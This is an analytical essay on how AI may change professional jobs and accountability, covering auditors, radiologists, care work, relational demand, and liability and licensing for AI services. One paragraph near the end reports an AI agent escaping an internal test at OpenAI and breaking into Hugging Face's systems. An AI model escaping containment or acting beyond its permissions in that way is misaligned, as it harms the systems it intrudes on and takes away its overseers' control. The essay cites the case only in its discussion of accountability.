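Suppose 100 auditors each sign 50 audits a year, or 5,000 in total. If AI lets one auditor responsibly cover 500, ten auditors can sign all 5,000. Every audit still has a named person who can lose their licence over it, so accountability is fully preserved, but 90 of the 100 jobs are gone.

Growth in demand could save them. In general:

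posts afterwards ÷ posts before = growth in cases ÷ growth in cases per signatory

If the number of audits doubles, 20 posts remain. Keeping all 100 would take ten times as many audits, which is hard to imagine because the law largely determines how many companies need one. A legal limit on the number of audits per signatory would protect posts much better than the signature requirement does.

Scans are a more promising case than audits. William Blair's *The Biggest Misconception in the AI Jobs Debate* reports Garicano's argument that if AI makes reading scans almost free, doctors may scan patients more often and radiologists may have more work. Radiologists' pay, at least, shows no sign of collapse. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, their average income in the US was $520,000 in 2025, over 48% higher than in 2015.

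In an interview published as William Blair's *Monthly Macro The Work AI Cannot Reach*, Garicano also said that a strong bundle of tasks might itself persist, leaving people with more than leftovers such as liability. If it does, speeding up one task saves only part of the worker's time. Works in Progress reports that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis. If that share were 40%, and AI made diagnosis ten times faster, the whole job would still take 64% as long as before. Each radiologist could then cover about 1.6 times as many patients, rather than ten times as many.

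The word "responsibly" may set a limit as well. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, models how people keep the skill to catch AI errors. In the model the skill grows when they work through cases themselves and fades when they only approve AI output. The minimum share of cases they must work through is:

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here γ is the rate at which skill fades, φ the rate at which people learn, and π the share of cases in which the AI fails. With Bauer's values for audit (0.30, 0.50 and 0.20), h is 0.75. An auditor who fully works three-quarters of her cases can handle at most a third more cases than before, even if approving the rest takes no time.

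This assumes that people learn only from AI failures. If they learned half as much from checking correct output as from failures, h would fall to 0.50 and she could cover twice as many cases.

| What limits the signatory | Cases per signatory, compared with before | Posts left out of 100 if demand is flat | Growth in cases needed to keep all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing until ten times the caseload | 10 | 10 | 900% |
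| Working through half the cases to keep her skill | 2 | 50 | 100% |
| Other duties taking up 60% of her time | 1.6 | 64 | 56% |
| Working through three-quarters of the cases | 1.3 | 75 | 33% |

Bauer chose these parameters to get the order of magnitude right rather than estimating them, so the range matters more than the exact rows. The limits on skill also hold only if someone enforces them. A firm under price pressure could let its auditors approve everything and not discover for years that they had lost the ability to object.

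### The senior job and the junior one

The signatory arithmetic counts all posts equally, but the losses may fall mostly on junior staff. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how a labour market groups tasks that need different levels of expertise. A job's wage reflects its most expert task, so giving simple tasks to an expert wastes expensive time. But if someone else does them, each worker who takes over has to reconstruct what the previous one did. Employers weigh the wasted expert time against this reconstruction when they decide where one job ends and the next begins.

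Suppose a senior accountant costs $100 an hour and a junior $40, and a set of working papers takes five hours to prepare. The papers cost $500 if the senior prepares them herself. They cost $300 if the junior prepares them and the senior spends an hour understanding them, so the firm hires a junior. With AI, the senior can produce the papers herself in an hour, for $100. She already knows the client, so she doesn't need extra time to reconstruct how the papers were prepared. The firm keeps the senior, whose job now includes preparing the papers, and no longer needs the junior.

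In Gans's model, protecting a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. The cost of handing work over, which protects the senior role in Garicano's account, is part of the reason the junior role disappears.

How automation changes a job depends on the technology. Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that anyone can pass work to it and take work from it. If running the machine requires knowledge of the case, automation can widen a job in the middle of the range. Reducing the context lost in handovers can also regroup tasks without automating any of them. In an earlier abstract, Gans writes that a skill that had no effect on pay before AI can become the main thing an employer pays for. Willingness to sign might be one such skill.

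Losing the junior posts also causes trouble later, because seniors usually start out as juniors. Garicano concedes that junior career ladders are being disrupted. If Bauer is right that people learn to catch errors by working through cases, a profession that stops giving cases to its juniors will eventually run short of people competent to sign off on its work.

### When care becomes too expensive to reward

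Even if a worker keeps both her tasks, her employer may no longer want her judgement. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) develop this possibility in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*; Jin Li is also one of the three economists behind the bundling model. They argue that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Since employers can't observe effort directly, they would have to pay more to get people to be careful.

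An example with invented numbers follows the steps of their model. A careful worker always produces a result worth $100. A careless one does so 80% of the time and otherwise produces nothing of value. Care costs the worker $10 of effort per case and carelessness costs $6. The firm pays only for good results, and to make care worthwhile it must pay at least:

(10 − 6) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $20

This leaves the firm $80. Assuming the worker has no better option elsewhere, the firm could pay only $6 on average for careless work, but it would then make 80 − 6 = $74, so it pays for care instead.

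Now AI cuts the effort cost of careful work to $9 and of careless work to $3. The payment needed to sustain care rises to (9 − 3) ÷ 0.2 = $30, which leaves the firm $70. Careless work leaves it 80 − 3 = $77, so it switches. The worker used to earn $10 more than the job cost her, and that is gone. The firm is worse off too, at $77 instead of $80. (It may be unable to avoid this by banning AI, because workers can adopt it on their own.)

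Fahn and colleagues call the result a bad job, meaning one that is narrow, standardised and badly paid, with little discretion or responsibility for quality. This poses a problem for the view that authority holds jobs together, because the employer can keep a person in the job while taking away their authority.

Liability may soften the effect. The model assumes that a worker's pay can't fall below zero, so she never has to pay for a failure. An auditor whom clients can sue has a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on her bonus. So I expect the problem to be worse in customer support than in statutory audit.

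### Social work, where fault is hard to prove

Liability can hold a job together only if someone can prove fault and the person at fault can pay. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy in Tallinn, compares five occupations on these points. The main question in the model is whether a provider's promise to pay for failures can show clients that its staff still have the skill to catch AI errors. Skilled staff let fewer errors through, so the promise costs a skilled provider less, and an unskilled one can't afford to match it.

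A promised payment fully compensates a client on average only if the payment multiplied by the chance of proving fault at least equals the loss. In Bauer's audit example, the loss is €15,000 and the chance of proof is 85%, so the provider must promise about €17,600, which is within the €25,000 it can afford.

Social work, which Bauer calls "the break case", looks very different. Agencies keep extensive records, but these rarely establish what caused the harm, and several agencies share responsibility. Bauer puts the chance of proof at 25% and the loss at €40,000, so the promise would have to be €160,000. An individual social worker, earning fees of roughly €55 an hour, can afford about €2,500.

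The promise is therefore no guide to the skill of individual social workers or small providers in any of the 12 legal settings that Bauer examines. For auditors, it indicates skill over 69% of the skill range in individually negotiated German contracts and 75% in private British ones, but it fails in both American settings. In social work, it works only for organisations with at least about 30 times an individual's resources, and even then it fails under standard-form contracts in Germany or where the state takes over liability. These figures come from assumed values, not court records, but the gap between €2,500 and €160,000 is so large that moderate errors would hardly matter.

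Social work also complicates Garicano's point that untraceable faults strengthen a job because clients want someone to blame. In Bauer's model, such faults weaken liability, because a client who can't prove fault can't collect. Both can be true, since blaming someone takes much less evidence than suing them. But liability then gives human workers the least support in a job where the harm can be severe and its causes are obscure.

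Other forms of accountability may still work there. Bauer notes that criminal duties to protect and professional regulators can distinguish good individual practitioners from bad ones. Bauer leaves both out of the model because they don't operate through money. A regulator can ask a social worker why she closed a case even if no court could establish that closing it caused the harm.

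## The view that care is a relationship and not a task

Garicano's explanation of why an employer might keep a person in a job doesn't depend on clients caring who serves them. Allison Pugh, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, pays more attention to clients. In *The Last Human Job* (2024), she argues that much of the value of therapy, medicine or teaching comes from something that happens between two people while they do the tasks.

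### Connective labor

Pugh calls this connective labor, which she defines as "seeing the other and having the other feel seen" (quoted in Eisenberg, *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*). A doctor can understand a patient perfectly and still fail at it if the patient doesn't feel seen. Connective labor overlaps with relational work but doesn't require a continuing relationship, since a hospital chaplain may do it in a single visit.

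Pugh talked with and observed more than 100 workers, mainly therapists, doctors and teachers. *The Irreducible Link*, Thomé's 2025 review of the book, reports that Pugh also interviewed some of the people they served and some designers of AI systems, and spent 300 hours observing clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory. Research of this kind can show how people connect and what gets in their way, but measuring how much the connection improves anyone's health or exam results takes trials.

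Pugh concludes that nobody can standardise this work without damaging it. Workers use posture and gesture, improvise, and recover from their own mistakes. For example, a teacher who wrongly accuses a pupil of copying and apologises the next morning may end up with a better relationship with the pupil than before, but no task list would include the apology.

She also argues that connection has value of its own, for the worker as well as the client, and rejects the idea that it is only "engine grease" that helps the real work go smoothly. This makes part of her claim hard to test, because she could count losing a warm teacher as a loss even if the pupils' marks stayed the same.

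Pugh builds on Arlie Russell Hochschild's account of emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983). Hochschild's best-known example is the flight attendant who must manage her own feelings because the airline is selling her smile. Hochschild was mostly concerned with the toll this takes on the worker, while Pugh is more interested in what the worker and client create together.

The ethics of care, a branch of moral philosophy, treats the client's response as part of the work. Nel Noddings argued in the 1980s that caring is incomplete until the other person receives it as care. Joan Tronto separated care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and attending to how the person responds. A list of tasks mostly covers the third of these. For example, the task "Record patients' vital signs" doesn't include noticing that a patient has stopped eating or taking responsibility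 for the problem.

Task data capture some of this. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 US workers to rate 171 O\*NET tasks. The workers associated the tasks less exposed to AI with emotional awareness, meeting people in person and building relationships. But Pugh argues that connection also happens during tasks that nobody would label as relational. A nurse may hear about a patient's fall at home while measuring his blood pressure. If a machine takes the reading, an exposure score measures the time saved but not the conversation that may be lost.

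### Scripts came before software

Employers had started to reduce connective labor before AI arrived. Pugh describes organisations that script conversations, count encounters and require staff to record everything electronically. Thomé notes that these demands add to the actual work and take time away from it.

Pugh told Eisenberg that scripting degrades the work, which leads people to automate it. She said people decide they "might as well automate" connections that are already going badly, and that nobody sets out to automate a good relationship with a therapist.

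A hypothetical clinic limits appointments to 15 minutes, then adds a checklist that takes five minutes and a record that takes four, which leaves six for anything else. Patients get used to a doctor who reads out questions while typing. When a company offers software that asks the same questions, patients lose very little by switching, because the clinic has already removed most of what the software can't provide.

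This is a problem for exposure scores too, because the 2023 rubric's quality test depends partly on whether patients would mind a model's help. They are less likely to mind when the care they get from people is already poor, so a task can become exposed because an employer has made the job worse, even if the technology hasn't improved.

Pugh's account also implies that keeping a human in the role is not enough. In mission-driven organisations, such as a school in a poor district, she found workers at risk of burning out. Where profit came first, managers counted and monitored care. Professionals who had plenty of time for each person mostly served the rich. The places she describes as doing better have mentors, a shared culture of connection and, above all, time.

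If paperwork is part of the trouble, AI could help by doing it. Pugh is wary of this division of labour. At one Silicon Valley school, "content specialists" taught brief lessons to small groups, while "advisers" sat with their computers open and met each child once a week. She fears that a poorer school would save money by keeping only the advisers and leaving the teaching to machines. Her worry is more about budgets than AI, and a school could avoid this problem by spending the savings on more time with each child.

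### Norms that AI can imitate

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives a philosophical version of the argument. It starts from the observation that the same behaviour can be right in one role and wrong in another. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, and it replies that it has to change the subject. That reply might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor but would look like a fault in a mental health screener.

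In their model, relationships serve different functions, each with its own norms. Care means meeting someone's needs without expecting a particular benefit in return. Transaction means exchange, and hierarchy means one person has legitimate authority over another. Therapists and tutors combine caring behaviour with authority, and are usually paid.

Earp and colleagues assume that AI systems will have no feelings for the foreseeable future. Such a system can behave caringly but can't care about anyone in the sense of wanting their welfare for its own sake. Its behaviour also depends on the company that provides it. They contrast this with a nanny whose employers can no longer afford her. The parents will try to prepare the child for her departure, and the nanny may want to help even though her contract doesn't require it. An AI provider has no such built-in motive. When an update stopped the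 companion app Replika from returning users' sexual advances, some users said the change had harmed them.

Therapists and tutors also have authority, and a good teacher sometimes uses it to override what a pupil wants for the pupil's long-term benefit. If legitimate authority requires the capacity to take moral responsibility, an AI tutor can only act as if it had authority, like a child who orders her older siblings about. Earp and colleagues leave open whether authority requires this capacity, and they expect that people may defer to a capable AI teacher anyway.

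The argument from care is much weaker for paid roles than for friendships, as Earp and colleagues largely accept. A nurse would also stop washing and feeding patients if her pay stopped. Hospitals don't discipline nurses for feeling no affection, and a nurse who feels none can still do her job well.

The argument from authority is stronger. When a counsellor breaks a client's confidence to protect someone else, it matters that she has the authority to make that decision and will have to answer for it, whatever she feels about the client. So in professional roles, AI seems to have the most trouble meeting norms about accountability and discretion, rather than norms about inner feeling.

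### Who speaks and who decides

Some evidence suggests that people who try such systems have similar concerns. In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) draw on two of their earlier studies, one of which was about advance care planning, where people set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Participants evaluated prototype AI agents that would represent their values later on. They cared less about technical accuracy than about whether the agent would make *their* decision or the *right* decision, and they distrusted agents that seemed to improve on what they had said.

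Suppose a woman has told such an agent that she never wants to be on a ventilator. Years later she is unconscious with pneumonia, and her doctors expect her to need a ventilator for only a week. The agent infers that she would accept it. That may well be correct, but her brother still needs to know whether he is hearing her wishes or the agent's inference about them, and whether the decision is his. If the agent's authority is unclear, everyone could be left unsure who had decided, though Sim and Choo note that a clearly limited agent could ease the burden on relatives.

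The other study gave AI-written suggestions to peer supporters, people who help others partly by drawing on their own similar experiences. The supporters welcomed optional prompts that reduced mental strain, but overly directive suggestions seemed to shift responsibility away from them and make them less present.

This is modest evidence. The paper is a short workshop contribution that doesn't give the number of participants, and people's worries about a prototype may fade once they are used to it. But both groups asked about accountability without prompting from economists or lawyers.

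### How AI supporters talk

Being seen is hard to measure, but one part of it can be observed in transcripts. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) labels what the supporter was doing at each turn in 7,515 conversations from 13 datasets. The labels include "exploring", which means asking about the person's feelings or experiences, and "reflecting", which means repeating or rephrasing what the person has said in a supportive way.

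One proposed test of whether a reply gives something back is to swap the person's details for unrelated ones and see if the reply still makes sense. A reply counts if it depends on what this particular person said. "That takes courage" doesn't count, because it would suit almost anyone.

Human counsellors in the study reflected about 44 times for every 100 times they explored. AI supporters had 0.09 times the humans' odds of reflecting rather than exploring, so in the same setting they would reflect roughly four times per 100 explorations. Their odds of affirming, such as telling someone they deserve a raise, were a third of the humans' odds.

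Part of this gap may come from the labelling. A typical AI reply combines a reflection, reassurance and a question in one turn, and the method gives the whole turn a single label for its main function. A reflection followed by a question can be labelled as exploring. But Ting and colleagues also noticed that people usually answer the question and ignore the reflection before it. Noddings would say that these people did not receive the care that the reflection offered.

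The data have other weaknesses. Several of the AI datasets consist of two models talking to each other, and another uses GPT-4, now an old model. Ting and colleagues also report that supporters changed roles between 62% of consecutive turns in human conversations but only 36% in human-AI ones. That comparison is less reliable because one of the datasets they class as human-AI has human supporters and simulated clients.

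The gap can also be partly closed. When the researchers told a model which role to take at each turn, based on how humans move between roles, its mix of roles came 70–85% closer to the human one than with an ordinary prompt. They tested this only in simulated conversations, so it is unknown whether real people would feel better supported. If developers can close such gaps, the case for human carers would have to depend on who is talking or on measured results, rather than on how AI systems currently talk.

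### Paying for a human

In the April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, economist Alex Imas argues that as AI makes most goods cheap, spending will move to a "relational sector". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined this sector as the goods and services that people value partly because a human helped to provide them.

The same mechanism moved workers out of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Machines made food cheap, and because people could only eat so much, they spent their higher real incomes on other things. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and most of the rest to changes in relative prices. He expects the next shift to favour nurses, therapists, teachers, craftspeople and performers.

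The evidence that human origin matters comes from an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints described as having different degrees of AI involvement. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-generated print by 21%.

These percentages measure how much exclusivity adds, not how much more people would pay for an ordinary human-made print. They are also a poor guide to care, since patients don't usually want a nurse more when the next ward has none. Earp and colleagues raise the possibility that a patient may value the fact that a nurse is giving him some of her limited attention, but an auction of prints doesn't test that. Imas argues that the result extends to nurses, therapists and teachers, but ran no experiment on any of them.

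Other experiments give less support, even for creative goods. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. In the first of three studies, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for games AI had designed alone and 37 cents for games people had designed with an AI coding agent. Across the studies, AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, a statistically insignificant difference. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

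People can also rate work more highly when they think a human made it, without being willing to pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story, but not the amount they would pay to finish reading it.

A minute of a computer game is very different from a year of therapy. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between a particular maker and buyer might produce the preference they failed to find. None of these experiments tested such familiarity, which is the condition that matters most for relational work.

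Philip Trammell, another economist, doubts that people buy more human contact in the long run as they get richer. In a comment on the essay, he writes that the rich have probably always spent more than the poor on human performers. Yet society is now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and almost none of its spending goes to performers, presumably because people kept inventing other things to buy. The objection seems stronger for concerts than for nursing, since spending on health care has grown enormously, though some of that increase went to drugs, scanners and buildings.

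Garicano replies in Silicon Continent that the relational sector is real but too small to be the whole answer, because most office workers are neither artisans nor carers. He expects more of the surviving work to come from what organisations need than from what customers want.

Even if Imas is right about demand, some people might still not get good care. In his account, human services become more expensive relative to everything else, and richer households buy more of them. Pugh describes the same future, in which the wealthy get a person and the poor get a bot. Which patients get a human would then depend heavily on what insurers and governments agree to pay for.

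### Rushed care, shame and low pay

For many people, the alternative to AI is a ten-minute appointment, a waiting list or nothing, rather than a good therapist or an attentive nurse. Pugh calls this the "better than nothing" defence of AI and replies that staff shortages result from political choices, including the choice to spend large budgets on technology. She may well be right about the cause, but that is not much help to someone who needs to talk to somebody tonight. For that person, the relevant comparison is between AI and no care at all.

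Some people would also rather not be seen by another person. Thomé describes Pugh's concern that patients who are ashamed to discuss their illness with a doctor may start avoiding doctors altogether. Earp and colleagues suggest that such patients may find it easier to talk to an AI system. Pugh answers that recognition has no human value when it carries no risk of human judgement.

That answer seems too quick. A man who has never told anyone about his drinking may need to tell software first, because it can't think less of him. We need research to learn whether he then tells a doctor or keeps talking to the software, since we can't learn this from the definition of connective labor.

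Connection isn't always good for the client, either. Thomé points out that salespeople and politicians use the same skills for their own purposes, which the book mentions only in passing. Making a lonely customer feel seen can be the first step in selling him something he doesn't need. Tronto's account deals with this better than Pugh's definition because it requires the carer to take responsibility for the other person's need.

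Caring work has also long been praised but poorly paid. In 2002 Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre found that Americans in caring occupations earned less than comparable workers in other jobs. Pugh gives a recent example from a Roosevelt Institute study of on-demand nursing platforms, where nurses underbid one another for shifts. The platforms penalise them for staying late to tell the next nurse about a patient. Humans still do this work, which is hard to automate, but the platforms discourage the part of it that Pugh values most.

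Imas's theory doesn't guarantee that this will change. He says nearly 50 million Americans already work in the more relational parts of the economy. If five million people who lost other jobs joined them, the supply of workers would rise by about a tenth, and pay would tend to fall unless demand also grew. Licensing would protect nurses and therapists from some of that competition but would do little for home care aides, who often spend more time with the same person than any nurse or therapist does.

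## The view that companies and insurers can take over accountability

When a home care aide injures a client, the client's lawyer will usually pursue the agency that employs her, because the agency has insurance and she probably has few savings. The agency answers for the injury even though nobody in its office touched the client. The same arrangement may be good enough for software. People who take this view agree with Garicano that somebody must answer for harm, but they don't think it has to be whoever does the work.

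### Employers and insurers already pay

The legal name for this arrangement is vicarious liability. An employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual reasons given are that the employer profits from the work, has some control over how staff do it, and can afford to pay or insure. These reasons apply at least as well to a hospital that runs an AI system.

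The doctrine doesn't easily extend to software, because it requires an employee who was at fault, and in law software is neither an employee nor capable of fault. A patient would normally have to show that the hospital was careless in choosing or supervising the system, or that the product was defective. Lawmakers could fix this by treating the system's error as if a member of staff had made it.

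Vicarious liability also makes the employer pay for an employee's error without ending the employee's own accountability. A nurse who gives ten times the prescribed dose still has to explain it to her manager, and perhaps to a licensing board. If software replaces her and makes the same error, the hospital can still be liable, but no one has to explain having made it.

### Few injured patients ever claim

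People who hold this view reply that holding individuals to account works badly anyway. The classic evidence is a 1991 study by Russell Localio and colleagues, part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study. Reviewers examined the records of more than 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and identified 280 injured by negligent care. Eight of the 280 filed a malpractice claim, or about 1.5% when weighted to represent the whole state. Most of the claims that patients did file concerned events the reviewers did not class as negligent injuries.

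These data are old, but David Studdert and colleagues found a similar pattern in Utah and Colorado in 1992, where 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue. So the courts hold few negligent clinicians to account, and the patients who do sue often sue clinicians who were not negligent.

The gap is weaker evidence about accountability in general, because a clinician who is never sued may still have to face colleagues, an employer or a licensing board. Patients who don't claim against a doctor also won't necessarily claim against a company, especially if they can't tell that software made the mistake. A company does have one advantage, since it can search every case its system has handled for the same error and contact the people affected, but it is doubtful that it would do so without a legal duty.

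Many people also have no professional for an AI service to replace. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, an overview of a model law for US states, argues that patients often wait months for a specialist while consumer health apps spread without oversight. It says that people harmed by these apps have no recourse. That is too strong, since they can sue the maker, but they can't count on it having insurance. Someone choosing between an uninsured app and a licensed, insured one doesn't give up a human professional's accountability by choosing the insured one.

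### Software as a product

One legal route treats a faulty AI system like a faulty appliance. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives AI systems as an example of the software it covers (European Union, 2024). The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date.

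The change matters most for harm without a physical injury. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the directive, includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health" in the damage people can claim for. A user whose depression demonstrably worsened could therefore claim, but one who wasted a year on useless advice probably could not.

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, a briefing on the original proposal, adds that missing software updates can count as a defect if the manufacturer controls them, and that victims face a lighter burden of proof in some circumstances. Both changes help people who have no way to inspect the software.

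The rules also help with a practical problem that Freddie Spindler, a law graduate, describes in the Open University's *'Sue me, please'*. If a robot supplied from abroad botches a roof, and its supplier blames an update from another company, the homeowner may spend years finding out whom to sue. A human builder is easier to identify and find. The directive covers products made outside the EU, and online platforms can also be liable if they act like any other seller or supplier, so the homeowner has a better chance of finding a defendant they can realistically sue.

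It may be harder to show that an AI system is defective. Suppose a triage system misses one serious case in 100 and nurses miss three. A patient whose case the system missed has been harmed, but the company can argue that the system is safer than nurses and therefore not defective. A nurse could make a similar defence, since not every missed case is negligent. The directive also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from its definition of a product. Developers may argue that a chatbot's advice is information too, and courts will have to decide whether it counts as part of the software.

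Governments could avoid both arguments by compensating people without requiring them to prove a defect. The directive allows this, and some member states already run such schemes for harm from medicines.

### Licensing the AI service

The other route is to license the service, as states license clinicians. Version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's model law, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would create a new type of health care provider, a company with a state licence to treat patients using AI. At the highest level of autonomy, the AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case.

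An applicant needs malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000, a physician as medical director, and a named official who can receive legal papers. The state has 30 days to check that the application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the application needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once its official swears that the company meets the requirements. That licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first.

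New licensees normally spend two years on a provisional licence. During that time the state can limit the number of patients, or require physicians to confirm a set number of cases before the AI works alone. To get a full licence, the company must show that its service performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in a similar specialty.

In negligence law, the prudent professional is a standard for judging one decision. The model law also uses it as a benchmark for average performance. These uses can conflict, because a system could make fewer errors than cardiologists overall and still send home a patient whose heart attack any cardiologist would have recognised. The model law keeps the older standard for individual cases. When a patient reasonably relies on a licensed service, a provider–patient relationship exists, which carries a professional duty and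 civil liability. That largely solves the problem with vicarious liability, because the company owes the duty itself and nobody has to find an employee at fault.

Other provisions favour the companies. Those in substantial compliance during the provisional period get a cap on non-economic damages, such as damages for pain, unless they were grossly negligent or worse. The cap matters most to children and retired people, who can claim little for lost income. A rule that materially restricts what the AI may do needs both substantial evidence of a safety risk and approval from two-thirds of an advisory board. No other licensing board may restrict clinicians' use of a licensed service.

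### Opposition from both sides

Legislators introduced earlier versions of the idea this year in the two states that have considered it, Idaho and Iowa, and both versions failed, according to the physician Azra Bihorac's essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

Opponents objected for different reasons. In Iowa, where the bill advanced in the House in March, Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) quotes a lobbyist for independent physicians who said that professional boards already have rules that evolve with medicine. In Idaho, Miller's *House Bill 945* (2026), a review for the free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation, scored the bill −6, partly because its licences, fees and insurance requirements would make it harder to enter the market. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators,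 has posted a version of the proposal, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate.

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a practitioner, as the title and subtitle of its *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* make clear. The AMA accepts that AI will change physicians' tasks, but Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the association remains adamant that AI can't replace physicians. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes another AMA policy, which would require AI tools to work within a physician-led team.

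But the AMA doesn't reject every kind of licence. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, a news report for Becker's Hospital Review, writes that the AMA's October framework requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. Bihorac found a footnote in that framework that defines licensure as permission for AI to work "in a defined clinical capacity" and distinguishes this from a licence to practise medicine. So the AMA would license AI to perform a function rather than license it as a provider, which is what the Cicero Institute proposes.

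Whether the state authorises only a function or treats the company as the provider affects who answers to the patient. If it authorises only a function, a physician or hospital can remain the provider. Bihorac objects that if the company is the provider, the licence binds a company while software makes the decision, and the law shields the one physician in the structure. That protection is narrower than the objection suggests. Being named medical director does not "by itself" make someone liable for the AI's output, but a director who ignored repeated warnings might still have to answer for that. Bihorac is right that a director answers for much less than a treating physician does.

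Both camps have money at stake. The model law warns against rules that protect the incomes of existing professions, and Bihorac replies that the law's damages cap and insurance provisions protect the incomes of AI companies. Some support for licensing comes from academic medicine. *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter support licensing clinical AI, with a national oversight office. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal in which hospitals would also decide what a licensed system may do on their premises, and could switch it off if its results fell below a threshold. That would give an institution near the patient the power to act, which a state licence alone doesn't guarantee.

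### When nobody controlled the system

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame them. We can't blame the machine either, because it isn't a moral agent.

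The argument is stronger against moral blame than against liability. Courts already make people pay for harm they couldn't control. If a tiger escapes from a well-built cage and injures someone, the owner is liable because they chose to keep a tiger. A company that chooses to deploy an unpredictable system is in much the same position.

People also control more than Matthias's argument suggests. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, notes that a forum such as a regulator can question and sanction the party responsible for an AI system, even if that party didn't choose each output. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, says the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no human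 directed each one. But people at OpenAI had decided to tell the agent to pursue advanced hacking, make it less likely to refuse, and rely on containment that failed, and they can be asked to justify those decisions.

A gap in accountability remains when everyone was careful. Suppose a developer tests a system thoroughly and a clinic monitors it well, but it still gives one patient disastrous advice for reasons nobody could have anticipated. The patient can be compensated under strict liability, but nobody deserves blame. The same is true of some human errors, though, and the medical profession already tolerates those.

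### When the company cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than that. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a small company with $2 million in assets runs an AI triage service. A faulty update would cause $20 million of harm. Safety testing costs $400,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an update from 5% to 1%. Testing is worthwhile for society because it prevents an average of $800,000 of harm a year (4% of $20 million). But the company would lose at most $2 million, so testing saves it an average of only $80,000 a year, which is less than the testing costs.

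The table shows what changes under different arrangements. It assumes that each premium equals the insurer's expected payout and that the company pays for harm above the insured amount until its $2 million runs out.

| Who bears the loss | What testing saves the company each year | Worth $400,000 to the company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company, if it owned at least $20 million | $800,000 | Yes |
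| The company, with only $2 million | $80,000 | No |
| $3 million of insurance, cheaper if the company tests | $200,000 | No |
| $20 million of insurance, cheaper if the company tests | $800,000 | Yes |
| $20 million of insurance at the same price either way | $0 | No |

Compulsory insurance solves the problem only if it covers most of the possible harm and the insurer can tell which companies are being careful. If the insurer can't tell, full insurance pays the victims but removes the company's financial reason to test its systems. This is a serious possibility with AI systems, because insurers will have little claims history to go on at first.

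The Cicero Institute's model law addresses insolvency by requiring an approved plan for winding the company down and insurance that continues after a policy ends, for as long as patients can bring malpractice claims plus one year. But the coverage it gives as an example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, roughly what a single specialist might carry. A faulty update can harm thousands of patients in a week, far more than one doctor could. The law does require the state to consider the scale of the service, and how strictly the state did so would matter more than almost anything else in the law.

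Individual workers often can't pay the damages a court might award either. Bauer's social worker, for example, could afford to promise only about €2,500. A large company can pay far more compensation than she can. But she can also be struck off, and she can't then reapply as a different person, whereas the founders of a failed company can start another one. Regulators could deal with this by licensing the people who run AI services as well as the companies.

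### A system with nothing to lose

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, raises the separate objection that even a rich, well-insured company can't make its software afraid. A person tempted to cut a corner knows they may suffer for it later, and that knowledge affects the decision before anything goes wrong. Software has no career or licence to lose. When it causes harm, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

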